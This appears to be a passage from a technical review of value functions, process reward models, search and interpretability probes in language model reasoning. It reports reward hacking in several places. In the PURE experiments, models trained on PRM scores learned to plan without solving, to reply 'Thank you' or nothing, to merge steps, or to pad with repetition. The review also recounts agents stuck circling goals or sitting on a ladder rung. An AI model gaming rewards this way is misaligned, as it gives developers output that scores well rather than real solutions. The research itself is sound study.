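A gap of 2.33 standard deviations gives a limit of about 16 candidates, and a gap of one standard deviation gives fewer than three. Dalal and colleagues expect search beyond the limit to do worse than taking a single sample, but this does not follow from their assumptions. If every candidate has the same error distribution, the correct one is still more likely than any other to get the top score, so choosing by score beats choosing at random from the same pool, whatever its size. A real decline requires errors that favour bad candidates, as in the table above.

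Their experiments fit that reading. With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they kept up to four prefixes and sampled four continuations from each. One scorer was perplexity, a measure of the policy's confidence in its own text, which favors fluent writing whether or not it is correct. Wider search with perplexity lowered accuracy from 59.7 to 54.3 percent for Llama and from 42.4 to 38.5 percent for Mistral, and left Qwen unchanged. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, wider search raised accuracy for all three models, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The PRM was still helping at the widest setting, so these runs do not show at what width it would stop helping.

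### Search beside long chains of thought

Reasoning models now do much of this search inside a single long solution, where one policy tries an approach, checks it, and goes back if it fails. DeepSeek tried tree search for R1 and gave it up. Explicit search also helps less when the policy corrects its own mistakes, because good and bad prefixes then differ less in value.

*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) points out that in long solutions, one policy has to both plan and carry out the plan over thousands of tokens, and errors can begin almost anywhere. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a theoretical advantage for beam search over best-of-N, using an analysis that allows for imperfect scorers. Search can also make up for smaller size in models that do not write long chains of thought. *Taming Speculative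 Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B with PRM-guided search roughly matched Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of math problems.

A stronger policy without search can outperform a weaker one with search. In the Value-Guided Search tests, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 69.8 percent with one attempt per problem, while the best result with search was 61.0 percent, from the 14-billion-parameter solver. Wei and colleagues caution that comparisons between papers are unreliable because reported gains mix the effects of search with differences in model size, computation used for scoring, and hardware.

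Their survey recommends explicit search where a program can reliably check the outcome, as in mathematics with known answers or code with tests, and reports typical gains of 10 to 40 percent over writing a single solution. It advises against search on easy problems, on open-ended writing, and wherever the scorer's ratings are only weakly related to correctness. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which tree search beat simple reranking only when the scorer was right at least 90 percent of the time.

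## What happens when step values are used as training rewards?

In reinforcement learning, developers can subtract a value estimate from the reward as a baseline, as PPO does with its critic, or give it to the model as a reward for each step. Errors in the estimate do more damage when it is used as a reward, because they affect what the model learns to do and not just how noisy the training is.

### Value estimates as baselines

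The basic policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(R-b(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $b$ is the baseline. On average, the baseline contributes nothing to this sum. At any prefix $s$,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

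because the probabilities of all the possible actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The proof allows $b$ to be badly wrong. It only requires $b$ to be the same for every action available at $s$, so the baseline may depend on the prefix but not on the action the policy takes there.

Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two next steps, which lead to success 75 and 25 percent of the time, and receives those success rates as rewards. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward makes the update to the better step's logit, the number that the network converts into its probability, +0.125 whichever step the policy samples. With a baseline of 10, far above either reward, the update is −4.625 when the policy samples the better step and +4.875 when it samples the worse one. The average is still +0.125, but a real run has a limited number of samples and could easily move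 the logit in the wrong direction.

Shan and colleagues argue that value estimates therefore resist reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend, and that PRMs used as rewards do not. PPO is only partly protected. With $\lambda$ below 1, the critic's errors can change the average update, because its estimates for later prefixes depend on the action. The baseline can also affect the update through clipping, because PPO clips positive and negative advantages differently and the baseline affects an advantage's sign.

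### Paying for value and paying for progress

Suppose the estimated values after the three steps of a solution are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Using these values as rewards gives the model 1.6 in total. If the model then restates its last result, the value stays at 0.9 and the total rises to 2.5. Rewarding the changes in value between steps instead gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the restatement adds nothing.

| Values after each step | Sum of values | Sum of changes |
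|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 (padding) | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 (an error, then a repair) | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.2, 0.9 (a shortcut) | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The sum of values gives the highest reward to padding and the lowest to the shortcut. The sum of changes is the same in every row because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the final value minus the initial one.

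Researchers met this problem long before language models. One early experiment rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a goal, and the agent learned to circle the goal indefinitely, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) recount in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, when it is safe. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add

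$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The optimal policy stays the same, however poor the potential is. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

Tasks that end need an extra condition, which Grześ (2017) derives in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. With no discount, the total reward for a solution that ends in state $s_N$ is

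$$R+\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every solution to a problem, so it cannot affect which solution is best. The final potential can differ between solutions and change which is best, so it has to be zero. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without a discount, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no real reward. Similarly, if the value model scores a persuasive wrong answer at 0.9, the language model is rewarded for that score unless the developer subtracts it when the solution ends.

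With no discount and a final potential of zero, the rewards from any state $s_t$ onwards add up to $R-\Phi(s_t)$. The next step would get the same weight if $\Phi$ were used as a baseline, which is why changes in value are a safe reward.

The guarantee applies to differences between the values given by a single value function. A model that predicts each step's advantage directly, such as a process advantage verifier, can make errors that do not cancel. The exact advantage function of an optimal policy is a safe reward, but Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues (2024) in which agents trained on learned approximations of it did poorly.

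### How models have exploited step rewards

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM's scores as rewards, and recorded how the training failed. They had trained the PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, and it was good for its size, with an F1 of 57.5 on *ProcessBench*.

In the standard method, each reasoning step's return is the sum of its own score and all later ones. Training with this method collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. To fix this, PURE replaces the sum with the lowest score from that reasoning step onwards, and gives zero to any step after the worst one. The invented scores below show the difference for a solution with two sound planning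 steps and two wrong steps.

| Step | PRM score | Summed return | Minimum-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 4 (wrong) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

When step values are summed, training makes the planning more likely and the attempted solution less likely. Cheng and colleagues found that their models learned to plan without solving anything. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes such failures more generally to the errors that add up when imperfect scores are summed.

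Training with the minimum form stayed stable for much longer and produced better models. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. The last column is for models trained with PRM scores for all the problems and answer checks for a tenth of them.

| Model | Before training | PRM scores | Answer checks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
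| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Models trained with PRM scores also needed only about 30 percent as many training steps to reach a given accuracy on MATH as models trained with answer checks alone. The combined method's 5.0-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is fragile, because 4.5 points of it come from one small benchmark, AMC23. Its leads of 3.8 and 2.7 points on the other two models do not depend as heavily on AMC23.

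These figures describe the best checkpoint saved during each run, and every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually went wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this happened at step 270, when PRM scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The models had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it detected no error in these replies. The minimum form also allows this exploit, because adding a step can never raise the lowest score, and a model can therefore do well by stopping before it writes anything that might score poorly. In the example above, stopping after the two planning steps would raise the minimum from −0.5 to 0.9.

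The baseline caused another failure. An early version compared each step's score with the average step score of other solutions, which penalised solutions with many steps. The model learned to write each solution as a single step, so the PRM had no separate steps to score.

Answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main experiments, but not when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores. The model then began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates. The answer checker passed these solutions, and the PRM did not detect the repetition because its training data contained none like it.

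### Why DeepSeek gave up process rewards and tree search

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, so large gains do not require step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process rewards among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. General reasoning has no clear division into steps. Judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. A learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training.

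DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but judged their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. It also limited preference-based reward models to the final 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's last stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek modeled its attempt at tree search on AlphaZero. A value model guided the search for answers, and DeepSeek then trained both the policy and the value model on the results, intending to repeat the cycle. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the policy could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step and was hard to train, so the cycle did not produce steady improvement. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that these failures do not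 show the methods cannot work. It gives reasons for the failures but no measurements.

*DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and calculated advantages from the values stored in the tree. It reports that search and finer credit for steps both contributed to its gains. Learning from the wrong solution the model was most confident in, rather than a random wrong one, raised average accuracy by 0.86 points.

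### Step rewards that keep up with the policy

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that makes the PRM easier to retrain. PRIME uses an implicit PRM, which scores each token using the log-probability ratio of two language models and only needs labels for whether final answers are correct. Checking the policy's answers already provides those labels, so PRIME can update the PRM on every new batch of solutions. Each token's advantage combines the answer check with the PRM's scores from that token onwards.

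Training started from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on example solutions. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 percent on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9 percent for the same method with answer checks alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40 percent as many steps. Each step took 28 percent longer, so PRIME was about twice as fast overall. It also kept its lead in longer runs and with 16 solutions per problem instead of four.

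Updating the PRM was essential to this. Cui and colleagues trained another PRM in advance on 500,000 extra examples and then froze it. At first it distinguished right solutions from wrong ones well, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed, while the accuracy of the updated PRMs rose. The best of the updated PRMs began as a copy of the starting policy and initially scored every token zero.

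They also compared the two uses of a value estimate directly. If $q_{t-1}$ is the implicit PRM's value for the text before token $t$ and $q_T$ is its score for the finished solution, the advantages are

$$\text{baseline: } R-q_{t-1}\qquad\qquad \text{reward: } R+\sum_{i=t}^{T}(q_i-q_{i-1})=R+q_T-q_{t-1}$$

Using the values as a reward worked much better than using a baseline, whether the baseline came from the implicit PRM or an ordinary critic. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs are more useful than value models in this kind of training.

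PRIME's gain may come more from a learned score for the whole solution than from assigning credit to the right steps. The two advantages differ only by $q_T$, the final potential that Grześ requires to be zero. Since $q_{t-1}$ does not depend on token $t$, the baseline proof applies to it, and the average update is the same as if the model had received $R+q_T$ at the end of the solution. The step rewards therefore change the objective only by adding $q_T$, a learned score that can distinguish between solutions that the answer checker marks the same. This account would also explain why a frozen PRM did worse, because the policy can learn to exploit a fixed $q_T$.

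*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents whose results are not simply right or wrong by training the implicit PRM on pairs of attempts at the same task. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that the original design fits only the score of the complete solution to the final answer, even though developers then use the scores of prefixes. It trains the values of prefixes directly instead.

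Results are mixed. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that process reward models rank finished solutions better than outcome reward models do but have no advantage in reinforcement learning, probably because small training sets make the process models' scores noisy. TPPO's 2026 gains came from a better baseline, without step rewards. Cui and colleagues' finding that baselines did not help may therefore apply only to the critics they tested.

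### Treating means as ends

Marklund and colleagues argue more generally against mixing value into a reward. Some states are valuable only because of what they lead to, and an agent rewarded for being in one may never move on. They show with a three-state example that even mixing in a little value can produce the worst possible behaviour.

The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to move, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching a middle state, which has a reward of −1. From there, it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent always returns to the common state. It aims to maximise its average reward over unlimited time.

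With $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, an agent that always moves spends most of its time waiting in the common state and earns an average reward of $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)=0.97$. A flawed reward function might give the middle state a reward of $M/20=5$ instead of −1, because that state leads to the goal.

| Behaviour | Average reward as measured | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.03 | 0.97 |
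| Stay in the middle state | 5.00 | −1.00 |

The agent that maximises the flawed reward stays in the middle state forever and gets the lowest true reward possible. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of mixing as the number $\beta$ in

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value under the best policy, ignoring changes of scale or a constant shift. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.02. Their theorem covers any fixed degree of mixing, however small, provided $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The size of a dangerous mixture thus depends on the environment.

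Such mixtures can arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. The usual method assumes that a person comparing two short stretches of behaviour considers only the reward within each, but people also consider where each stretch leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves in this way, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, even with unlimited data. They link this to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a possible remedy, modelling people's choices as depending on both reward and value and learning the two separately.

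Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever an agent cannot visit high-reward states often but can remain in valuable states that give little reward themselves. Reasoning tasks fit this description fairly well. A correct answer ends the solution, so the model can collect that reward only once, but it can prolong a promising partial solution by restating earlier steps. A PRM trained on rollouts predicts value, so a developer who trains on the sum of its scores is rewarding value directly.

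The theorem does not apply directly, because solutions have a length limit and a model can stall and still answer at the end. With a limit of 100 steps and a value of 0.9 per idle step, 99 idle steps earn about 89 and a correct answer adds 1. The best policy under this reward would waste nearly all its tokens and then answer correctly. But the final reward is so small compared with the rest that training would do little to correct a model that reached the limit without answering.

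The example also uses the value under the best policy, which stays fixed whatever the agent does, while a step value changes with the policy. If a model learns to stall until it is cut off, the true value of its prefixes falls to zero. An estimator that keeps learning from the model's solutions would then stop rewarding the stalling, but a frozen estimator would continue to reward it.

The failures in the PURE experiments resemble the agent stuck on the ladder but had a different cause. The PRM in those experiments scored correctness instead of value, and the models gained by leaving out steps that might lose them reward, not by collecting the same reward repeatedly. Rewarding changes in value would prevent a model from collecting the same reward repeatedly, provided the developer also sets the final potential to zero.

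## Do models contain value estimates they were not trained to give?

Developers train critics and process reward models to predict success, but they rarely train the policy to do so. A policy could still develop an internal estimate of its chance of success, because this would help it decide when to check a step or abandon an approach. Researchers have looked for such an estimate in the probabilities a model gives to tokens and in its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

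### Reading a policy as a value function

By a short argument from reinforcement-learning theory, every language model already is a value function. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where a policy earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied on top of the ordinary reward. If $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus, the best policy is

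$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Theorists call these $Q^*$ and $V^*$ "soft" values because they include the bonus. A language model converts its logits $\ell(s,a)$, one for each possible next token, into probabilities. At a sampling temperature of $\beta$, the conversion is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\ell(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\ell(s,a')/\beta}}$$

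The two formulas are the same if $Q^*=\ell$. A token leads to exactly one next prefix $s'$, so a soft Q-function must also satisfy $Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^*(s')$. Rearranging gives the reward for which the model's behaviour is optimal:

$$r(s,a)=\ell(s,a)-V^*(s')$$

with $V^*$ equal to zero once the text has ended. Rafailov and colleagues' own version also penalises departures from a reference model, which adds a term to the reward but leaves the argument intact. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) extends the result from single tokens to whole reasoning steps.

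The argument applies however the model behaves, and the values it yields are partly arbitrary. Suppose that at some prefix a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, with $\beta=1$. Logits of 1.386 and 0 produce those probabilities, and so do logits of 101.386 and 100. The soft value of the prefix is 1.609 in the first case and 101.609 in the second, although the model behaves identically. The inferred reward also changes, but only by a shaping term of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell proved does not affect which policies are optimal.

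Now shift the logits at every prefix until the soft value is zero everywhere. The reward for each token becomes $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is highest for the tokens the model was already most likely to write. For any policy $\mu$, the expected total of reward and bonus is then

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big]$$

This is never above zero, and it equals zero only when $\mu=\pi$. The model is therefore optimal for the goal of producing the text it already produces. The same is true of a model that produces random tokens or one that answers every question wrongly. So the soft Q-function reading does not identify a particular goal, and it is not evidence that a model predicts its own success.

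The reading has more content when developers choose the reward first and train the logits to fit it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, do this with a reward for correct answers. Adding up the errors in the soft Q-function over a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ gives

$$V_\theta(x)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{R}{\beta}$$

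where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $V_\theta(x)$ is the soft value computed from the logits for the first token. Training reduces the square of this total. On six mathematics benchmarks, the method averaged 1.3 points more than GRPO, and it outperformed PPO with 22.5 percent less training time. But the overall level of the logits matters only at the first token, because it cancels everywhere else. Any estimate for a later prefix has to come from the ratio of the two models' probabilities, as in an implicit PRM.

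### Judging text by its probability

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how well text can be scored with such ratios. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models and preferences between responses. The implicit kind scores a response by the logarithm of that ratio, while the explicit kind computes the score by applying a linear output layer to the model's activations at the end of the response.

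In a small controlled test, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, and both ranked the training responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit models were right only 2 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that guessing would give. Razin and colleagues attribute this to training that raises the probability of particular tokens, which can lower the probability of other tokens with the same meaning. For example, a model that learns to open with "Yes" has less probability left for "Certainly".

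On ordinary chat data, the implicit models again tended to do worse when paraphrase or translation changed the wording. They did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code, so their weakness is specific to wording.

An implicit reward model can also judge solutions that it cannot generate. In one task, a valid solution was a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models picked the valid route in 99.3 percent of unseen pairs but never generated a valid one. A model's failure to solve a problem is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information to judge a solution.

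These experiments used finished responses, so they do not measure value estimates for partial solutions. But the paraphrase test shows that activations can support a correct judgement when token probabilities support the opposite one, which is a reason to look for value estimates in the activations.

### Probes for correctness

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. It needs labelled examples, such as activations from solutions that ended in right and wrong answers. If the probe predicts the labels of new examples, the activations contain information about those labels.

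A probe can estimate whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model has written anything. In 2025, Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues introduced a linear probe that does this using only the activations that the question produces. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, ran the method on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC averaged 0.60 over competition mathematics and science questions, which means the probe ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong about 60 percent of the time.

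Probes do better once the model has written a possible answer. Reasoning models often reach several candidate answers in one solution, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to tell which were correct. They split solutions wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Another language model extracted the answer from each part and compared it with the true one. The probe took the last layer's activations at the end of the part as input, and many of the best probes were linear.

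Zhang and colleagues tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on logic puzzles, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME. The probabilities were fairly well calibrated on the kind of problem used in training, where the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

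Both results weakened on other problems, and calibration weakened more than ranking. A probe trained on the Llama model's MATH solutions still reached an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, but its calibration error was 0.28. Its AUROC on logic puzzles was 0.63.

These probes mostly detect whether an existing answer is correct, which is different from estimating value. Zhang and colleagues came closer to forecasting when they applied probes before the answer appeared. For the Llama model on MATH, accuracy in predicting whether the next candidate answer would be correct peaked at 79 percent. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through an attempt, 10 points lower at the halfway point and 5 points lower just before the end. Early activations therefore contained some information about the outcome, but most of the later improvement came in the second half of the attempt.

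Stopping the model when the probe's score was high enough cut token use by up to 24 percent without reducing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode correctness but fail to use it. The savings show that the models often continued after the information was available, but not that they failed to use it, because it could affect what a model writes next without making it stop. Training that rewards only the final answer also does little to discourage extra tokens.

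### Why decoding a quantity does not show that the model uses it

A probe learns from labels the model never receives, so it can combine information in ways the model does not. Activations record many facts about a prompt, including its subject, format and approximate length. If long questions are harder, a probe can predict failure from length alone. The model would then contain enough information to predict success without having computed a prediction.

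Researchers therefore intervene on the activations and look for changes in behaviour. They can push the activations in the direction a probe has learned, or set the relevant ones to zero. Pushing them shows that the direction can affect the output, though possibly at strengths that never occur naturally. Zeroing them shows that the output depends on something in those activations, which may be something other than the quantity the probe reads. Zeroing can also disrupt the network simply because the resulting activations are unlike any that occurred in training.

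Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, carried out both kinds of intervention on Qwen2.5-3B, which they had trained on a simple task called Countdown with DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero. In Countdown, a model has to combine a few given numbers into a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, for example, it might try 40 − 14 + 20 = 46 and then 40 × 14 / 20 = 28. The trained model always listed its attempts in the same format and marked each with a verdict such as "not 28" or "this works", so the researchers could examine each verdict at the same point in the format.

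Lee and colleagues found that linear probes predicted the verdict with over 90 percent accuracy from all but the first few layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model declare success after a wrong attempt, or failure after a correct one. They also found weights in the feed-forward layers that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these raised the probability of words such as "success" and "correct", and others raised the probability of Chinese words for failure.

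These weights look like the model's internal signal of success, but the model did not depend on them for its verdict. When Lee and colleagues switched off the 50 best-matching success weights in each layer of the network's second half, the word "this" became less likely after a correct attempt but remained the most likely next word, so the verdict stayed the same.

Attention heads had a much larger effect. A head carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and 33 of the model's 576 heads attended to the target number when the model reached it. With these heads off, the model rejected correct solutions in nearly all of 300 test cases and went on searching. Turning off just three of them was enough to cause this, and it also reduced the activity of most of the success weights to almost nothing. The heads evidently compare the attempt with the target, and the result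 reaches the output both through the success weights and by other routes.

Lee and colleagues describe the three heads as a necessary part of a larger circuit, because turning off other small sets of heads also disabled checking. The original Qwen model also depended on the 33 heads, but less on the three, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was harder to disrupt. Even with 351 of its 1,920 heads turned off, it usually rejected a correct solution at first and then corrected itself.

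This is good evidence that a model uses internal information about success, but Countdown attempts are unusually easy to check. The prompt contains the target, so the model only has to compare two numbers. Most reasoning problems give it nothing to compare its answer with. The Countdown circuit also checks completed attempts and does not predict whether unfinished ones will succeed.

### Prediction errors in Llama 3 70B

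The first strong evidence of something like a value function inside a language model came from games described in text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per round, each between left and right. Only the second choice earned a reward, so a good player had to learn which first choice led to the better options. The 70B model often found the best policy within 30 rounds, while the 8B version did no better than chance.

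Demircan and colleagues then fitted simple learning rules to Llama's choices. Q-learning, which uses TD errors to update its estimates of each action's value, fitted better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards, and much better than one that repeated past actions. They used sparse autoencoders to look inside the model for quantities matching those in Q-learning. These networks re-express activations as combinations of a few features at a time, which tends to separate quantities that are mixed together in the original activations.

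One feature in layer 34 of 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learner. Its activation jumped when there was an unexpected reward or an unexpected change in the game. Switching this feature off made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature in the same layer least correlated with TD errors did not make its play less like a Q-learner's. When Demircan and colleagues fixed the first feature's activation at a strongly negative level, later layers tracked both values and TD errors less closely.

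In a second experiment, Llama predicted the moves of separate Q-learning programs on a five-by-five grid. Its predictions were more accurate when the prompt gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones. Switching off four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the programs' TD errors clearly reduced its accuracy, while switching off the four least correlated features barely reduced it.

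The interventions make it likely that Llama used these features, although the controls were weak. The least correlated feature may have had little to do with the game, and a feature that tracked some other aspect of the rewards would have been a stricter control. The features may also represent more than reward. In a third experiment, Llama predicted the next item in a sequence without rewards, and its activations again contained signals resembling TD errors, this time for predictions of later items.

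The values in these experiments are for moves in a game whose rewards appear in the prompt. A model that can track these values does not necessarily estimate whether its own solution to a math problem will succeed.

### A sparse reward subsystem?

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou looked for that estimate in the model's own reasoning. Besides running the linear probe described above, they trained a small two-layer network to predict success at every token of a solution. They trained it by minimising its squared TD errors. Most experiments used Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning.

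Xu and colleagues then tested how much of the activation vector the probe needs. Each layer's vector is a list of numbers, or coordinates, and has 3,584 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ranked the coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well with 1 percent of the coordinates as with all of them. They call the remaining coordinates "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that respond to expected reward.

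A small set of coordinates can be enough because a success probability is a single number. The other 99 percent may also contain this information, since a network can store it in many places.

Xu and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with two versions trained with reinforcement learning. The models' top 1 percent of coordinates overlapped by about 44 percent, compared with 1 percent for random selections. Whatever these coordinates represent was therefore largely present before reinforcement learning.

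#### Predictions before the first token

The main tests measured the value probe's prediction before the model had written anything. Averaged over four models and two question sets, the value probe had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the linear probe and 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted better than the value probe on both sets.

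The 0.05 lead over question length probably overstates the probe's advantage. Xu and colleagues report the probe's score at whichever number of coordinates worked best, while the length measure had no comparable setting to tune. Their stated split also leaves only about 100 MATH problems for testing, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05. They chose TD training partly to keep the probe from relying on fixed properties of the question, but before the first token those properties are all it can use. At the end of the solution, when the probe could also draw on the completed answer, AUROC was mostly above 0.8 on another set of mathematics problems.

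#### Removing the value coordinates

One experiment set the top 1 percent of value coordinates to zero in one layer at a time. The 7-billion-parameter model normally solved 75.2 percent of 500 MATH problems. The table gives its accuracy after zeroing different sets of coordinates of equal size.

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value coordinates | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 |
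| Random | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Top coordinates of a probe for the next token | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important weights | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 |

Xu and colleagues then used the value coordinates of layer 2 to compare reasoning with factual recall. Accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 percent on grade-school mathematics and from 82.2 to 66.2 percent on science questions. It changed much less on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6 to 46.2 percent on one and falling from 27.2 to 24.2 percent on the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the coordinates may be specifically related to reward.

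The model clearly depends on these coordinates, but the experiment does not show what they do. A model without a value estimate should still be able to do arithmetic and write ordinary steps, just as a PPO-trained policy still works after developers discard its critic. The fall to 1.2 percent therefore looks more like general damage than the loss of a value estimate.

General damage could also explain why factual recall survived. Suppose zeroing the coordinates gives each token a 0.2 percent chance of ruining the answer. A five-token answer would then survive 99 percent of the time, but a 350-token solution only about half the time. A better control would be a long task that requires no judgement of success, such as copying or translating a text.

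Removing the next-token probe's top coordinates did no harm, even though they should matter a great deal to a model that works by predicting the next token. A large probe weight is therefore a poor guide to which coordinates the model relies on, and the damage from removing the value coordinates may have some other cause.

One possible explanation is the size of the activations, since a few coordinates in language models have unusually large values and removing them can be disruptive. Xu and colleagues tested several known kinds of influential coordinate and weight in layer 2, and intervening on them reduced MATH accuracy by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value coordinates. They still list large activations as a possible confound and note that a probe trained on different solutions might select different coordinates. They call the interventions preliminary and thank Nell Watson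 for an independent preregistered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but they do not report what it found.

Shifting the value coordinates up or down within their normal range would be a more informative test. If the coordinates encode a forecast that the model uses, lowering them should make the model check its work more or change its approach, while leaving its arithmetic intact. Xu and colleagues propose such steering as a next step.

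#### Changes in value and guided search

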